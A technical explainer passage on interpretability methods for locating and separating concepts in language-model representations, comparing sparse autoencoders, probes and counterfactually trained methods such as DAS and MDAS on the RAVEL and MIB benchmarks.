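# Locating and separating concepts in neural network representations: sparse autoencoders compared with counterfactually supervised methods

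## What it means to locate and separate a concept in a network

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One of its basic tasks is to find where a given concept is represented among the many numbers a network computes, and whether researchers can change that concept without changing others. Most of this work concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. A competent model continues "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". Somewhere between input and output, the network must therefore represent Paris's continent and language, and presumably its country, but it isn't obvious that each has a separate location.

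Locating and separating concepts matters both for understanding a model and for editing it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal might come from an internal concept of toxicity, or from the mention of a demographic group, which is merely correlated with toxic text. Models that work in these two ways could behave alike on the test set, but only the one that uses the concept of toxicity is likely to behave well on new requests. In editing, someone who corrects the country a model associates with a city does not want to corrupt the time zone it associates with that city.

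### From the word "Paris" to a list of numbers

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama2-7B, an open model common in these experiments, splits "Paris" into pieces, the last of which is "is". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which a stack of layers then revises. Each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers computes 4,096 numbers for every token. Such a list is called a hidden vector, or activation.

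Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each transformer layer as having an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts take their input from a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, and add their output back to it. Halfway up the network, the residual stream at the last token of "Paris" contains the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added, and researchers usually look there for what the model has retrieved about the city.

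Layers read from and write to the residual stream only through matrix multiplication and addition, so the stream has no privileged set of axes. If we rotated every vector in it and adjusted the matrices on either side to match, the network would behave exactly the same. We therefore have no particular reason to expect coordinate 1,207 to stand for "continent". The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are units writing to it. A single MLP typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions, and dozens of MLPs write to the same stream.

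### Why a concept is seldom a single neuron

A neuron here means one coordinate of a hidden vector in its original basis. The simplest arrangement would give each concept its own neuron, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

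Trained networks mostly look distributed. Many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Polysemanticity can arise in two quite different ways.

One is a mere choice of axes. Take a made-up network with two neurons that must store a continent *c* (+1 for Europe, −1 for Asia) and a language *l* (+1 for French, −1 for Japanese), and suppose it stores them along the diagonals:

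*h* = (*c* − *l*, *c* + *l*) / √2

The network represents Paris as (0, 1.41) and Tokyo as (0, −1.41). Copying the second neuron's value from Tokyo into Paris flips both attributes, while copying the first changes nothing. Each concept is spread across both neurons, but both can be recovered exactly, since (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 equals *c* and (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/√2 equals *l*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 45-degree rotation of this kind to show that neurons can be polysemantic even when the concepts don't overlap.

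The other way is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose the directions stand for France, Japan and Kenya. If only France is active, with strength *t*, then projecting the hidden vector onto the three directions gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. The common ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves *t*, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. If all three are active equally, the directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero, just as it is when none are active. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, such as countries when the network is representing a city, which has only one.

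Small networks have learned such arrangements in training. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a network trained to compress five input features into two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were active less often, networks of this kind represented more features than they had dimensions.

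In both cases, the target is a direction, which is a weighted sum of neurons, or a linear subspace, which is the set of points that several directions span. This is based on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as Zhang and McCoy (2026) state it in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, each concept has a vector, and the hidden vector is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present.

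They also point out a weakness. A network that reverses the sequence 2, 1, 7 can't be storing just the set {2, 1, 7}, since that would lose the order. Treating each combination, such as "2 in first place", as a separate concept would soon produce an unmanageable number of concepts. Zhang and McCoy propose instead that networks bind each content to a role and add up the bound pairs, an older idea known as a tensor product representation. When fitted to simple subject-verb-object sentences, this representation explained over 90% of the variance in the hidden vectors of three embedding models and over 60% in three large language models. Some concepts may also not fit a single direction. The survey by Mueller and colleagues cites work in which the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat linearity as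 a hypothesis to test and think a theory of interpretability should not assume it.

### Reading, using, locating, separating

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's hidden vectors. If a probe predicts a city's continent almost perfectly, this establishes a correlation, but not that later layers use the same information to produce "Europe". The probe may rely on the language or the country, from which the continent is easy to guess, or on a trace that no later layer uses. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the feature thought to encode the continent, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. The standard intervention gives the feature the value it takes on another input, such as a sentence about Tokyo.

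Shi and colleagues grade claims of this sort on six levels. The weakest is that some decoder predicts the concept from the hidden vector better than a guess made without that vector. The next three are that a stated class of decoders predicts the concept accurately, that the method recovers the actual directions, and that a reconstruction can replace the hidden vector while preserving behaviour. The two strongest are that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and that the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting those below it, and one can recover a direction without learning how the network uses it.

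A method can also locate a concept without separating it from others. If we copy the entire hidden vector for "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris" at a suitable layer, the model may well answer "Asia" when asked for the city's continent, which in a sense locates the continent. But the same copy would probably also change the answer about language from "French" to "Japanese", because the vector carries the city's other attributes too. Separating the continent from the language requires a smaller feature that, when copied, changes only the continent.

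It may not always be possible to fully separate two concepts. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), whose *RAVEL* benchmark tests this kind of separation, note that a city's country determines its continent, while its time zone only makes the country easier to guess. A network might have no internal state that corresponds to a Japanese city in Europe. They regard a failure to separate two attributes as possible evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. That seems fair, though the failure could equally come from a weak method.

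### Attributes of a thing and variables set by the prompt

In RAVEL's terms, Paris is an entity, "continent" is an attribute, and "Europe" is the value of that attribute for Paris. That value is the same in every sentence, but the context determines which attribute, if any, is needed to continue the text. "People in Paris speak" requires the language, while a sentence that only mentions the city requires no particular attribute. An experimenter can therefore keep the entity fixed and vary the attribute the prompt requires, or do the reverse.

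Other concepts exist only because of the prompt. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which country Paris is in and offers the options A. Japan, B. Kenya, C. France, D. Peru. A model might first work out that the right option is the third and then fetch the letter beside it. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests for variables of this kind. If the experimenter replaces the letters with others, the answer changes but the position stays at three, which distinguishes the two variables. In arithmetic problems, the corresponding variable is the carried digit, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. Neither the position nor the carried digit is a lasting attribute of any entity, and the token at which to look for such a variable may shift with the length of the question, so a method that does well on facts about cities may not do well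 here.

### Featuriser, inverse, chosen coordinates

The methods compared in the literature look very different, but Geiger and colleagues gave them a common form, which MIB adopts. It has three parts:

- a featuriser *F*, which maps a hidden vector *h* of *d* numbers to *k* new coordinates;
- an inverse *F*⁻¹, which maps those coordinates back to a hidden vector;
- a set of chosen coordinates Π, the feature proposed as the place of the concept.

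To edit a concept, one computes *F*(*h*), changes the coordinates in Π, applies *F*⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network on the result. In the two-neuron example, *F* is the 45-degree rotation and Π is the first new coordinate. Paris becomes (1, 1) and Tokyo (−1, −1). Putting Tokyo's first coordinate into Paris gives (−1, 1), and applying *F*⁻¹ gives the hidden vector (−1.41, 0), which represents a French-speaking city in Asia. Swapping the value of a single neuron between these two cities could not have produced this vector.

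If *F* leaves the vector unchanged, the features are sets of neurons. If *F* is a rotation, they are directions and subspaces, and the inverse is exact up to rounding. A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds hidden vectors from a long code with few active entries, also fits the scheme, but its inverse is approximate, so encoding and decoding a vector loses some information even without an edit.

For a set of features to count as separable, Geiger and colleagues also require that setting one feature and then another gives the same result in either order, and that setting the same feature twice leaves only the later value. The features can then be set independently at the point of intervention, but each may still affect more than one thing in the output.

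A researcher can test every neuron individually, but d neurons form 2ᵈ possible sets, and there are infinitely many directions. Researchers therefore need a training procedure to choose among sets or directions.

### Where the question came from

Neural network researchers have observed since at least the 1980s that single units take part in many concepts. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained networks whose concepts were patterns of activity over many units. Networks were then small enough to inspect by hand. As they grew, researchers turned to visualisation and, especially in the late 2010s, to probes, but then became concerned about how little they could conclude from a probe. According to Mueller and colleagues' survey, interventions on internal units became popular after 2020, when Vig and colleagues measured how much individual neurons and attention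 heads contributed to a language model's output.

A separate field, disentangled representation learning, had meanwhile been trying to train networks in which each coordinate of the representation matches one underlying factor of the data. Locatello and colleagues showed in 2018 that this is impossible from unlabelled data without further assumptions. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) connects that work to interpretability. One large difference is that disentanglement researchers design the representation from scratch, whereas interpretability researchers work with a network that is already trained.

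The standard of success comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model, with variables such as "continent" or "carried digit", is a faithful simplification of a detailed one with thousands of interacting numbers. Scientists have applied the theory to weather patterns and brains. Neural networks are much easier to study in one respect, because an experimenter can measure and set every number in them exactly.

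### Three degrees of supervision

Methods for learning a featuriser differ most in what their training data contain. RAVEL sorts them into those with no supervision, those with attribute labels and those with counterfactual labels.

| Supervision | One training example | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The hidden vector for "Paris" | Principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders |
| Attribute labels | The hidden vector for "Paris", with the label "Europe" | Probes |
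| Counterfactual labels | "Paris is in the continent of" and "Tokyo is a large city", with the expected output "Asia" | Differential binary masking, distributed alignment search |

Unsupervised methods can only use regularities in the hidden vectors. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, and a sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions and reconstructs each vector from a few of them. Attribute labels specify which concept to look for, but training on them still rewards correlation. Counterfactual labels specify what the network should output if the target concept's value came from a second input and everything else stayed the same, so training on them directly rewards a causal effect. Differential binary masking uses counterfactual labels to select existing coordinates, and distributed alignment search uses them to learn a new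 subspace.

When a sparse autoencoder is used to locate a concept, only the featuriser, the autoencoder itself, is unsupervised. It returns thousands of unnamed coordinates, and a further step must select the ones that make up a concept such as "continent". RAVEL selects them with a classifier trained on attribute labels. MIB uses a mask trained on counterfactuals, so there even the sparse autoencoder method gets causal supervision at the selection stage.

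Labels also have a drawback, since the researcher must guess in advance which variable the network uses. Mueller and colleagues' survey gives the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board in terms of black and white pieces. Nanda and colleagues later found that the model instead tracked "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so its representation of the board changed with every turn.

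## Testing a feature by swapping its value between inputs

The standard intervention, called an interchange intervention, gives a feature the value it has on another input. The input that the network processes to the end is the base, and the input that supplies the feature's value is the source. Researchers also use the looser term "activation patching", which includes zeroing a value or adding noise to it.

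Suppose we want to know whether a feature holds a city's country. With "Paris is a city in the country of" as the base and "Tokyo is a large city" as the source, we would:

1. run the model on the source and record the hidden vector at a chosen layer, at the last token of "Tokyo";
2. apply the featuriser to that vector and read the value of the feature;
3. run the model on the base as far as the same layer, apply the featuriser to the vector at the last token of "Paris", replace the feature's value with Tokyo's, keep every other coordinate, and convert the result back into a hidden vector;
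4. let the later layers continue from the edited vector, and read the next word the model produces.

If the word is "Japan" rather than "France", the feature carries country information that the model uses. We then repeat the swap with the base "Paris is a city in the continent of". Swapping a feature that holds only the country should leave the answer at "Europe". *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) gives the general rule that the expected answer comes from the source if the prompt is about the swapped attribute, and from the base otherwise.

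| What we copy from Tokyo into Paris | Answer to the country prompt | Answer to the continent prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | France | Europe |
| An ideal country feature | Japan | Europe |
| An ideal continent feature | France | Asia |
| The whole hidden vector | Japan | Asia |

The last row assumes that the vector contains everything the model knows about the city.

A swap takes the value from a real input because most other ways of setting a feature, as Huang and colleagues point out, give it values that no input would ever produce. The model's reaction to such values may reveal little about how it normally works. Even after a swap, the edited vector as a whole can be one that no input would produce, since it combines Tokyo's country with everything else about Paris.

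How well a swap works also depends on the layer. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, Chaudhary and Geiger found that swaps at the city's token worked less well after layer 7, because by then the model was moving information about the city to other tokens. Editing the city's token doesn't change the information that has already moved.

### Three scores, and why one half is the starting point

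Huang and colleagues turn the two columns of the table into scores. Let *A*(*E*) be the value of attribute *A* for entity *E*, so that country(Paris) = France. Let out(*b*, *s*) be the model's answer on base *b* after the feature takes its value from source *s*. The base mentions entity *E* and the source mentions entity *E*′. For a feature meant to hold *A*:

Cause = the share of swaps, on prompts about *A*, for which out(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*E*′)

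Isolation = the average, over every other attribute *B*, of the share of swaps, on prompts about *B*, for which out(*b*, *s*) = *B*(*E*)

Disentanglement = ½ (Cause + Isolation)

Suppose swapping a country feature changes the country in 80% of cases, leaves the continent unchanged in 60%, and leaves the language unchanged in 40%. The feature's isolation score is then 50% and its disentanglement score is 65%.

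That may sound respectable, but the useful part of the scale begins at one half. Swapping nothing never changes the target attribute and never disturbs the others, so it scores ½ (0 + 1) = ½. Swapping the whole vector always changes the target and always changes everything else, so it scores ½ (1 + 0) = ½. Rearranging the definition gives

Disentanglement = ½ + ½ [Cause − (1 − Isolation)]

where 1 − Isolation is the average rate at which swaps disturb the other attributes. The score exceeds one half only if the feature changes its target more often than it disturbs the rest. A feature that changes every attribute 30% of the time also scores exactly one half.

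This arithmetic holds when the two entities differ in every attribute and the vector carries all of them. In real tests, scores can be higher or lower. RAVEL's cities lie on six continents. If these were equally common and we drew sources at random, source and base would share a continent one time in six, and the expected answer after the swap would be the same as before. Swapping nothing would then have a cause score of 1/6 for the continent and a disentanglement score of 7/12, or about 58%. Scores can fall when a swap damages the vector, because the model may then give an answer that belongs to neither city, which counts as a failure whichever attribute the prompt is about. Whole-vector swaps in Llama2-7B averaged only about 40% across RAVEL's entity types, probably because the vector at one token doesn't contain all the model's information about an entity.

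### The design of RAVEL

Huang and colleagues chose entity types with many members and several attributes per member, so that whenever one attribute is swapped, there are others that should stay the same.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, continent, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Field, year of the award, year of birth, gender, country of birth |
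| Verb | 986 | 60 | Past tense, singular form, definition, pronunciation |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Colour, texture, size, biological category |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Industry, duties, place of work, gender bias |

Base inputs are attribute prompts, which mention an entity and require one of its attributes as the next word. Some are ordinary sentences, and others are fragments of structured data, such as a record with "Paris" in the city field and a blank continent field. Some include worked examples for other entities. Source inputs can be attribute prompts or Wikipedia sentences that mention the entity without requiring any attribute.

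The benchmark's documentation, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, includes a test pair with a neutral source. The base is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" and the source is "in what is now southern Vancouver". After the swap, the answer should be "Canada" if the feature is meant to hold the country, and "Japan" if it is meant to hold anything else. The source text continues with "Island", but this word isn't used in the scoring. To produce "Canada", the swap has to transfer a fact about Vancouver, because the source contains no answer to a country question that it could copy.

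The test only makes sense for facts the model gets right. If a model placed Tokyo in China, a perfect country feature would change Paris's country to "China", and this would count as a failure. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the entities and templates on which Llama2-7B did best, leaving 2,800 entities with accuracy between 94% and 97% depending on the type. They accepted latitudes and longitudes within two of the true value and checked open-ended answers, such as the duties of an occupation, by hand. GPT-2 small gets far fewer facts right, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five examples in each prompt. They also discarded cities whose names take more than one token, and ended up with 40 cities. Pairing each city with each gave 1,600 swaps per attribute. Scores for two models on "RAVEL" can therefore be based on quite different sets of facts.

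RAVEL has two splits, Entity and Context, named for what each holds out for testing. The Entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, with the same prompt templates throughout. A country feature fitted on Paris and Tokyo must work on, say, Lima and Nairobi. The Context split divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same, so a feature fitted on ordinary sentences about Paris may have to work when Paris appears in a structured record.

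The two splits can differ greatly in difficulty. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden vectors at layer 7 of Llama2-7B. On held-out templates the probes were almost perfect for every attribute, presumably because the training data already included each entity with its correct values. On held-out cities they reached 96% for the continent but only 13% for the longitude. Chaudhary and Geiger divided the swaps at random, without holding out cities or templates, to give sparse autoencoders the best chance of success. Their scores therefore measure a weaker kind of generalisation.

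### Matched swaps in a causal model and a network

Attributes of entities are a special case because the right answer after a swap is one of two known facts. For a variable inside a calculation, we first need a hypothesis about how the network does the calculation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result as an intermediate variable *S*, and then adds the third. This hypothesis is a small causal model, and we can intervene on it as we can on the network.

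On the base 1, 3, 5, the causal model computes *S* = 4 and outputs 9. On the source 4, 5, 6, it computes *S* = 9 and outputs 15. If we run the base with *S* fixed at 9, the output is 9 + 5 = 14. To make the same swap in the network, we take the part of the hidden state that we suspect holds *S* and copy its value from the source run into the base run. An output of 14 is evidence that we have the right part. An output of 9 suggests that the network doesn't use that part to hold *S*, and 15 suggests that we also copied the third number.

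MIB's track for locating variables generalises this. A submission pairs a variable *X* in a causal model *H* with a feature Π in a network *N*. The score is interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = the share of pairs (*b*, *s*) for which *N*(*b*) with Π set from *s* equals *H*(*b*) with *X* set from *s*

In *Causal Abstraction*'s framework, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) formulates it, the causal model and the network must agree for every input and every intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is a less strict measure of how often they agree, and we can estimate it from a sample. It also differs from ordinary accuracy, because a network that first added the second and third numbers would get every sum right but might have no internal state corresponding to *S*.

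RAVEL fits the same form. In the causal model that Mueller and colleagues use for it in MIB, the prompt determines a city and a queried attribute. The city determines three variables (country, continent and language), and the output is whichever of them the prompt queries. Setting the country variable to Japan therefore changes the output only on country prompts. MIB balances the data so that half of the base prompts query the target attribute, which gives

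IIA = ½ × (accuracy where the answer should change) + ½ × (accuracy where it should stay)

This is essentially the disentanglement score. The two weight the other attributes slightly differently, but swapping nothing and swapping everything still score one half each in the ideal case.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that the formula uses only the causal model's output, not the variables or mechanisms that produced it. They therefore replace the full algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer should follow a swap. For a multiple-choice question, the list is the option letters in order, and the rule is that the base takes on the source's position. Two causal models that make the same predictions for swaps of *X* would receive the same score even if their inner workings differ, so a high score does not favor one over the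 other. Mueller and colleagues accept this, and describe their metric as testing the variable rather than the whole causal model.

### How the choice of inputs defines the test

Two variables can only come apart if some pair of inputs makes different predictions for them. Take the earlier multiple-choice question about Paris, with options lettered A to D, where the right one is third and the answer is C. Whether a swap can tell the position of the right option from the letter of the answer depends on the source:

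| Source question | Expected answer if we swap the position | Expected answer if we swap the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right option second, letters A to D | B | B |
| Right option third, letters K to N | C | M |
| Right option second, letters K to N | B | L |

If the two inputs differ only in the position of the right option, swapping either the position or the letter should give the answer B, so a feature that encodes the letter could be mistaken for one that encodes the position. If only the letters differ, the two swaps should give different answers, but a proposed position feature gets a full score if swapping it has no effect. Changing both the position and the letters avoids both problems. MIB uses all three kinds of source input and averages the results, so part of its score for the position comes from pairs where swapping the letter would give the same answer.

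Mueller and colleagues encountered a real case of this with the carried digit in addition. In the base 27 + 64 = 91, 7 + 4 produces a carry. A natural source is 21 + 60 = 81, which has the same tens digits but no carry. Removing the carry from the base changes its answer to 81, but so does copying the tens digit of the source's answer. With such sources, swaps at the last token in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B appeared to have located the carry.

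A randomly chosen source such as 42 + 29 = 71 can show whether the swapped feature holds the carry or the tens digit of the answer. This source has a carry, like the base, so swapping the carry should leave the answer at 91, whereas swapping the tens digit should change it to 71. The apparent success disappeared with random sources, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that the swaps had probably been moving the tens digit. Better optimisation would not have revealed the error, because a feature holding the tens digit passed the original test perfectly.

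Isolation also depends on the experimenter's choices, because it is measured only against the other attributes they include in the test. Chaudhary and Geiger test a country feature only against the continent, while MIB also includes the language. Huang and colleagues test each city attribute against five others, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) does the same for language in Llama-3.1-8B. A feature could get a perfect isolation score in Chaudhary and Geiger's test even if swapping it changed the language every time.

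### Attributes that are linked in the world

Some lists include city attributes that cannot vary independently. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates a definition by Park and colleagues, under which two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined. The language of a word and the gender it refers to are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Country and continent are not, because no city is in both Japan and Europe. Yet a perfect score for a country feature requires the model to answer "Japan" when asked for a city's country and "Europe" when asked for its continent.

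Whether we can change Paris's country without changing its continent depends on how the model gets the continent. If it looks up the two facts separately, as in MIB's causal model, we can change one and keep the other. But a model might instead look up the country and infer the continent from it. Changing the country to Japan would then change the continent to Asia, even if we had found exactly the right feature and changed nothing else. For a city with five other attributes, this would limit the country feature's isolation score to 4/5 on pairs from different continents, and its disentanglement score to 0.9. If the model also inferred the language and the time zone from the country, the limits would be 2/5 and 0.7. A continent feature could still score perfectly in such a model, because changing the continent would not change the country.

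The form of the answers can also link two attributes. RAVEL's time zones have values like "Europe/Paris" and "Asia/Shanghai", so if a swap changes only a city's continent from Europe to Asia, the model must give "Asia" as the continent but still begin the time zone with "Europe". Latitude and longitude are only weakly related as facts about cities, but both are numbers with overlapping ranges, and Huang and colleagues found this pair among the hardest to separate.

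A model can sometimes represent two concepts separately even when they are linked in the world. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, Chaudhary and Geiger found subspaces for country and continent that scored about 95%, so that model can apparently separate the two even though the continent follows from the country.

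## Learning the location from counterfactual examples

Chaudhary and Geiger found those subspaces by training on the same kind of swaps they used for testing. The supervised methods minimise the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the expected answer after the swap. They don't directly maximise the share of correct swaps because a tiny change to a feature usually leaves every answer the same, so that share doesn't show which way to adjust the feature. Suppose we swap a proposed continent feature from Tokyo into Paris. If the network then gives "Asia" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if it gives a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.1. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers that define the feature in the direction that lowers the loss, while the network's own weights stay frozen.

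### Choosing among existing coordinates

Differential binary masking (DBM) leaves the coordinates as they are and learns which ones to swap. A choice between swapping and not swapping has no gradient, so DBM softens it. Each coordinate *i* gets a trainable number *mᵢ*, and the edited vector mixes the two inputs:

edited *hᵢ* = (1 − *sᵢ*) × base *hᵢ* + *sᵢ* × source *hᵢ*, where *sᵢ* = σ(*mᵢ*/*T*)

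The function σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature *T* controls how sharply it does so, and falls during training. Huang and colleagues lowered it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷. A coordinate with *mᵢ* = 0.01 starts with *sᵢ* = 0.73, a partial swap, but by *T* = 0.001 it has *sᵢ* = 0.99995. With *mᵢ* = −0.01, *sᵢ* falls from 0.27 to almost zero. For a feature meant to hold attribute *A*, they minimise

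Loss = cross-entropy(answer after the swap, *A*(*E*′)) + λ Σ|*mᵢ*|

The λ term is meant to keep the feature small. It pulls each *mᵢ* towards zero, where *sᵢ* stays at one half, so the final feature includes only the coordinates whose *sᵢ* is within a small tolerance of 1.

The same method works on larger parts of a network. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, learned a mask over the 1,640 attention heads and MLPs of LLaMA-13B to find the components that fetch the value of a variable *x* in a short arithmetic problem. When they trained only on swaps that should change the answer, they got ten components that changed it correctly in 93% of held-out cases. The answer should stay the same when these components are swapped in from a problem with the operation flipped, say from addition to subtraction, but it did so only 11% of the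 time. After training on both kinds of swap, the figures were 84% and 82%. Adding the second kind of swap also changed which components were selected. The first mask had selected a cluster of MLPs in late layers, which perhaps write the finished answer, while the second selected mostly attention heads in the middle of the model.

A mask can't isolate a concept that doesn't line up with the coordinates. In the two-neuron network from the start, Paris (0, 1.41) and Tokyo (0, −1.41) differ only in the second neuron, which carries both the continent *c* and the language *l*. Only that neuron's mask value *s*₂ matters, and the edited vector always has *c* = *l* = 1 − 2*s*₂. Any mask that changes the continent therefore changes the language by the same amount.

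### Learning new directions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the coordinates as well. It uses an orthogonal matrix *Q*, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one, and proceeds as follows:

1. multiply the base and source vectors by *Q*ᵀ, which rotates them into new coordinates;
2. replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source;
3. multiply by *Q* to return to an ordinary hidden vector, and run the later layers;
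4. compute the cross-entropy between the network's answer and the expected one, and adjust *Q* to reduce it.

*Q* starts out random, so at first no coordinate has a particular meaning. The concept ends up in the first *k* coordinates because training swaps only those.

In the two-neuron network with *k* = 1, DAS has a single thing to learn, the angle θ between its direction and the first neuron's axis. Swapping Tokyo's value into Paris along that direction gives

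*c* = cos 2θ − sin 2θ and *l* = cos 2θ + sin 2θ

| Angle θ | *c* after the swap | *l* after the swap | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (first neuron) | 1 | 1 | None |
| 45° | −1 | 1 | Continent changes |
| 67.5° | −1.41 | 0 | Continent changes, language is lost |
| 90° (second neuron) | −1 | −1 | Both change |
| 135° | 1 | −1 | Language changes |

The right direction for the continent is 45°, but whether DAS finds it depends on the training pairs. Suppose the network becomes more confident of "Asia" the further *c* falls below zero. If both attributes change together in every pair, as with Paris and Tokyo, the loss is lowest at 67.5°, because including part of the language direction lowers *c* further. Pairs in which the language changes the other way, from a Japanese-speaking European city to a French-speaking Asian one, would bring the optimum back to 45°, but few real cities form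 such pairs.

*Q* is a rotation in two dimensions here, but the same principle applies in more dimensions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which introduced DAS, tested it on a small network trained to decide whether (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*), which is true when both pairs of objects are equal or both are unequal. The hypothesis was that the network first works out whether *w* = *x* and whether *y* = *z*, then compares the results. With subspaces for these two variables, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on its training data, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%.

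The paper then examined what those subspaces contain by training a further rotation inside the one for *w* = *x*. No part of it carried the identity of *w*, since accuracy was 51%, about chance. The network apparently represented the relation without retaining the identities of the objects. DAS also found a subspace with a perfect swap score in BERT, an earlier language model, which had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This subspace was for a relation between two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal". But it split into a separate representation of each word, so it held the information needed to compute the relation rather than the relation itself. A perfect swap score therefore does not show which of the two a subspace contains.

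For a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, *Q* has 16.8 million entries, and keeping so many directions perpendicular is expensive. Most of them are also unnecessary, since the swap depends only on the subspace that the first *k* span. Huang and colleagues therefore learn just *k* perpendicular directions, as the rows of a matrix *W*, and compute

edited *h* = (*I* − *W*ᵀ*W*) × base *h* + *W*ᵀ*W* × source *h*

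Here *I* leaves a vector unchanged and *W*ᵀ*W* keeps only the part of it in the subspace. With *k* = 128, *W* has about 524,000 entries, and training on 1,000 pairs took about 50 seconds on one graphics processor. Any other set of perpendicular axes for the same subspace gives the same *W*ᵀ*W*, and therefore the same swap. DAS therefore can't single out particular axes within its subspace, and we shouldn't read a 128-dimensional country feature as 128 smaller concepts.

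### Adding a penalty for side effects

The losses above reward only the intended change. Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced along with RAVEL, adds a term for everything that should stay put:

Loss = cross-entropy(answer about *A*, *A*(*E*′)) + average over other attributes *B* of cross-entropy(answer about *B*, *B*(*E*))

The two terms correspond to the cause and isolation scores. In the two-neuron network, the extra term brings the best angle back to 45° even if all the pairs resemble Paris and Tokyo. Tilting further would lower the loss on the continent prompt by making "Asia" a little more likely, but it would raise the loss by more on the language prompt, where the expected answer is still "French".

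The same term can be added to DBM. It raised the average disentanglement score of DAS by 3.6 points on held-out entities and 8.3 points on held-out prompt templates, and the score of DBM by 1.5 and 4.1 points, respectively.

On held-out cities, MDAS raised average isolation from 51% to 90% but lowered the cause score from 73% to 57%. The language feature is an extreme case. On held-out templates, its isolation rose from 28% to 90% while its cause score fell from 54% to 20%. Its disentanglement score, which combines the two, therefore rose from 41% to 55%, even though swapping the feature now failed to change the language four times out of five. Swapping a feature that has very little effect will rarely disturb anything else, so a higher disentanglement score needn't mean that MDAS has located the concept better.

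### Probes use labels without interventions

Training a probe doesn't involve running the rest of the network. If every city resembled Paris or Tokyo in the two-neuron network, a probe could read the continent perfectly from the second neuron, and its training wouldn't penalise it for also picking up the language.

Adversarial probing aims to find all the information about an attribute, not just part of it. The version Huang and colleagues test learns a matrix *W* of the same form as in DAS, but uses it to delete a subspace, leaving (*I* − *W*ᵀ*W*)*h*. A linear classifier is trained to predict the continent from what remains, while *W* is trained to make it fail. The deleted subspace should then contain all the information a linear classifier could use to predict the continent. Later layers might use only some of that information, and this procedure doesn't show which.

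Swapping the subspaces to change the continent of held-out cities gave a cause score of 21% for the adversarial probe and 86% for DAS. The probe's score is not far above the baseline of about one in six for swapping nothing, although ordinary linear probes read the continent of unseen cities easily. Some of the gap probably comes from the size of the subspaces. Huang and colleagues chose each subspace's dimension for its disentanglement score, which favoured 32 or 128 dimensions for attributes that probes read well, whereas DAS and MDAS mostly did better with 512 or 2,048. The probe's smaller subspace also disturbed other attributes less, with an isolation score of 89% against 67% for DAS.

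### Which attributes come apart in Llama2-7B

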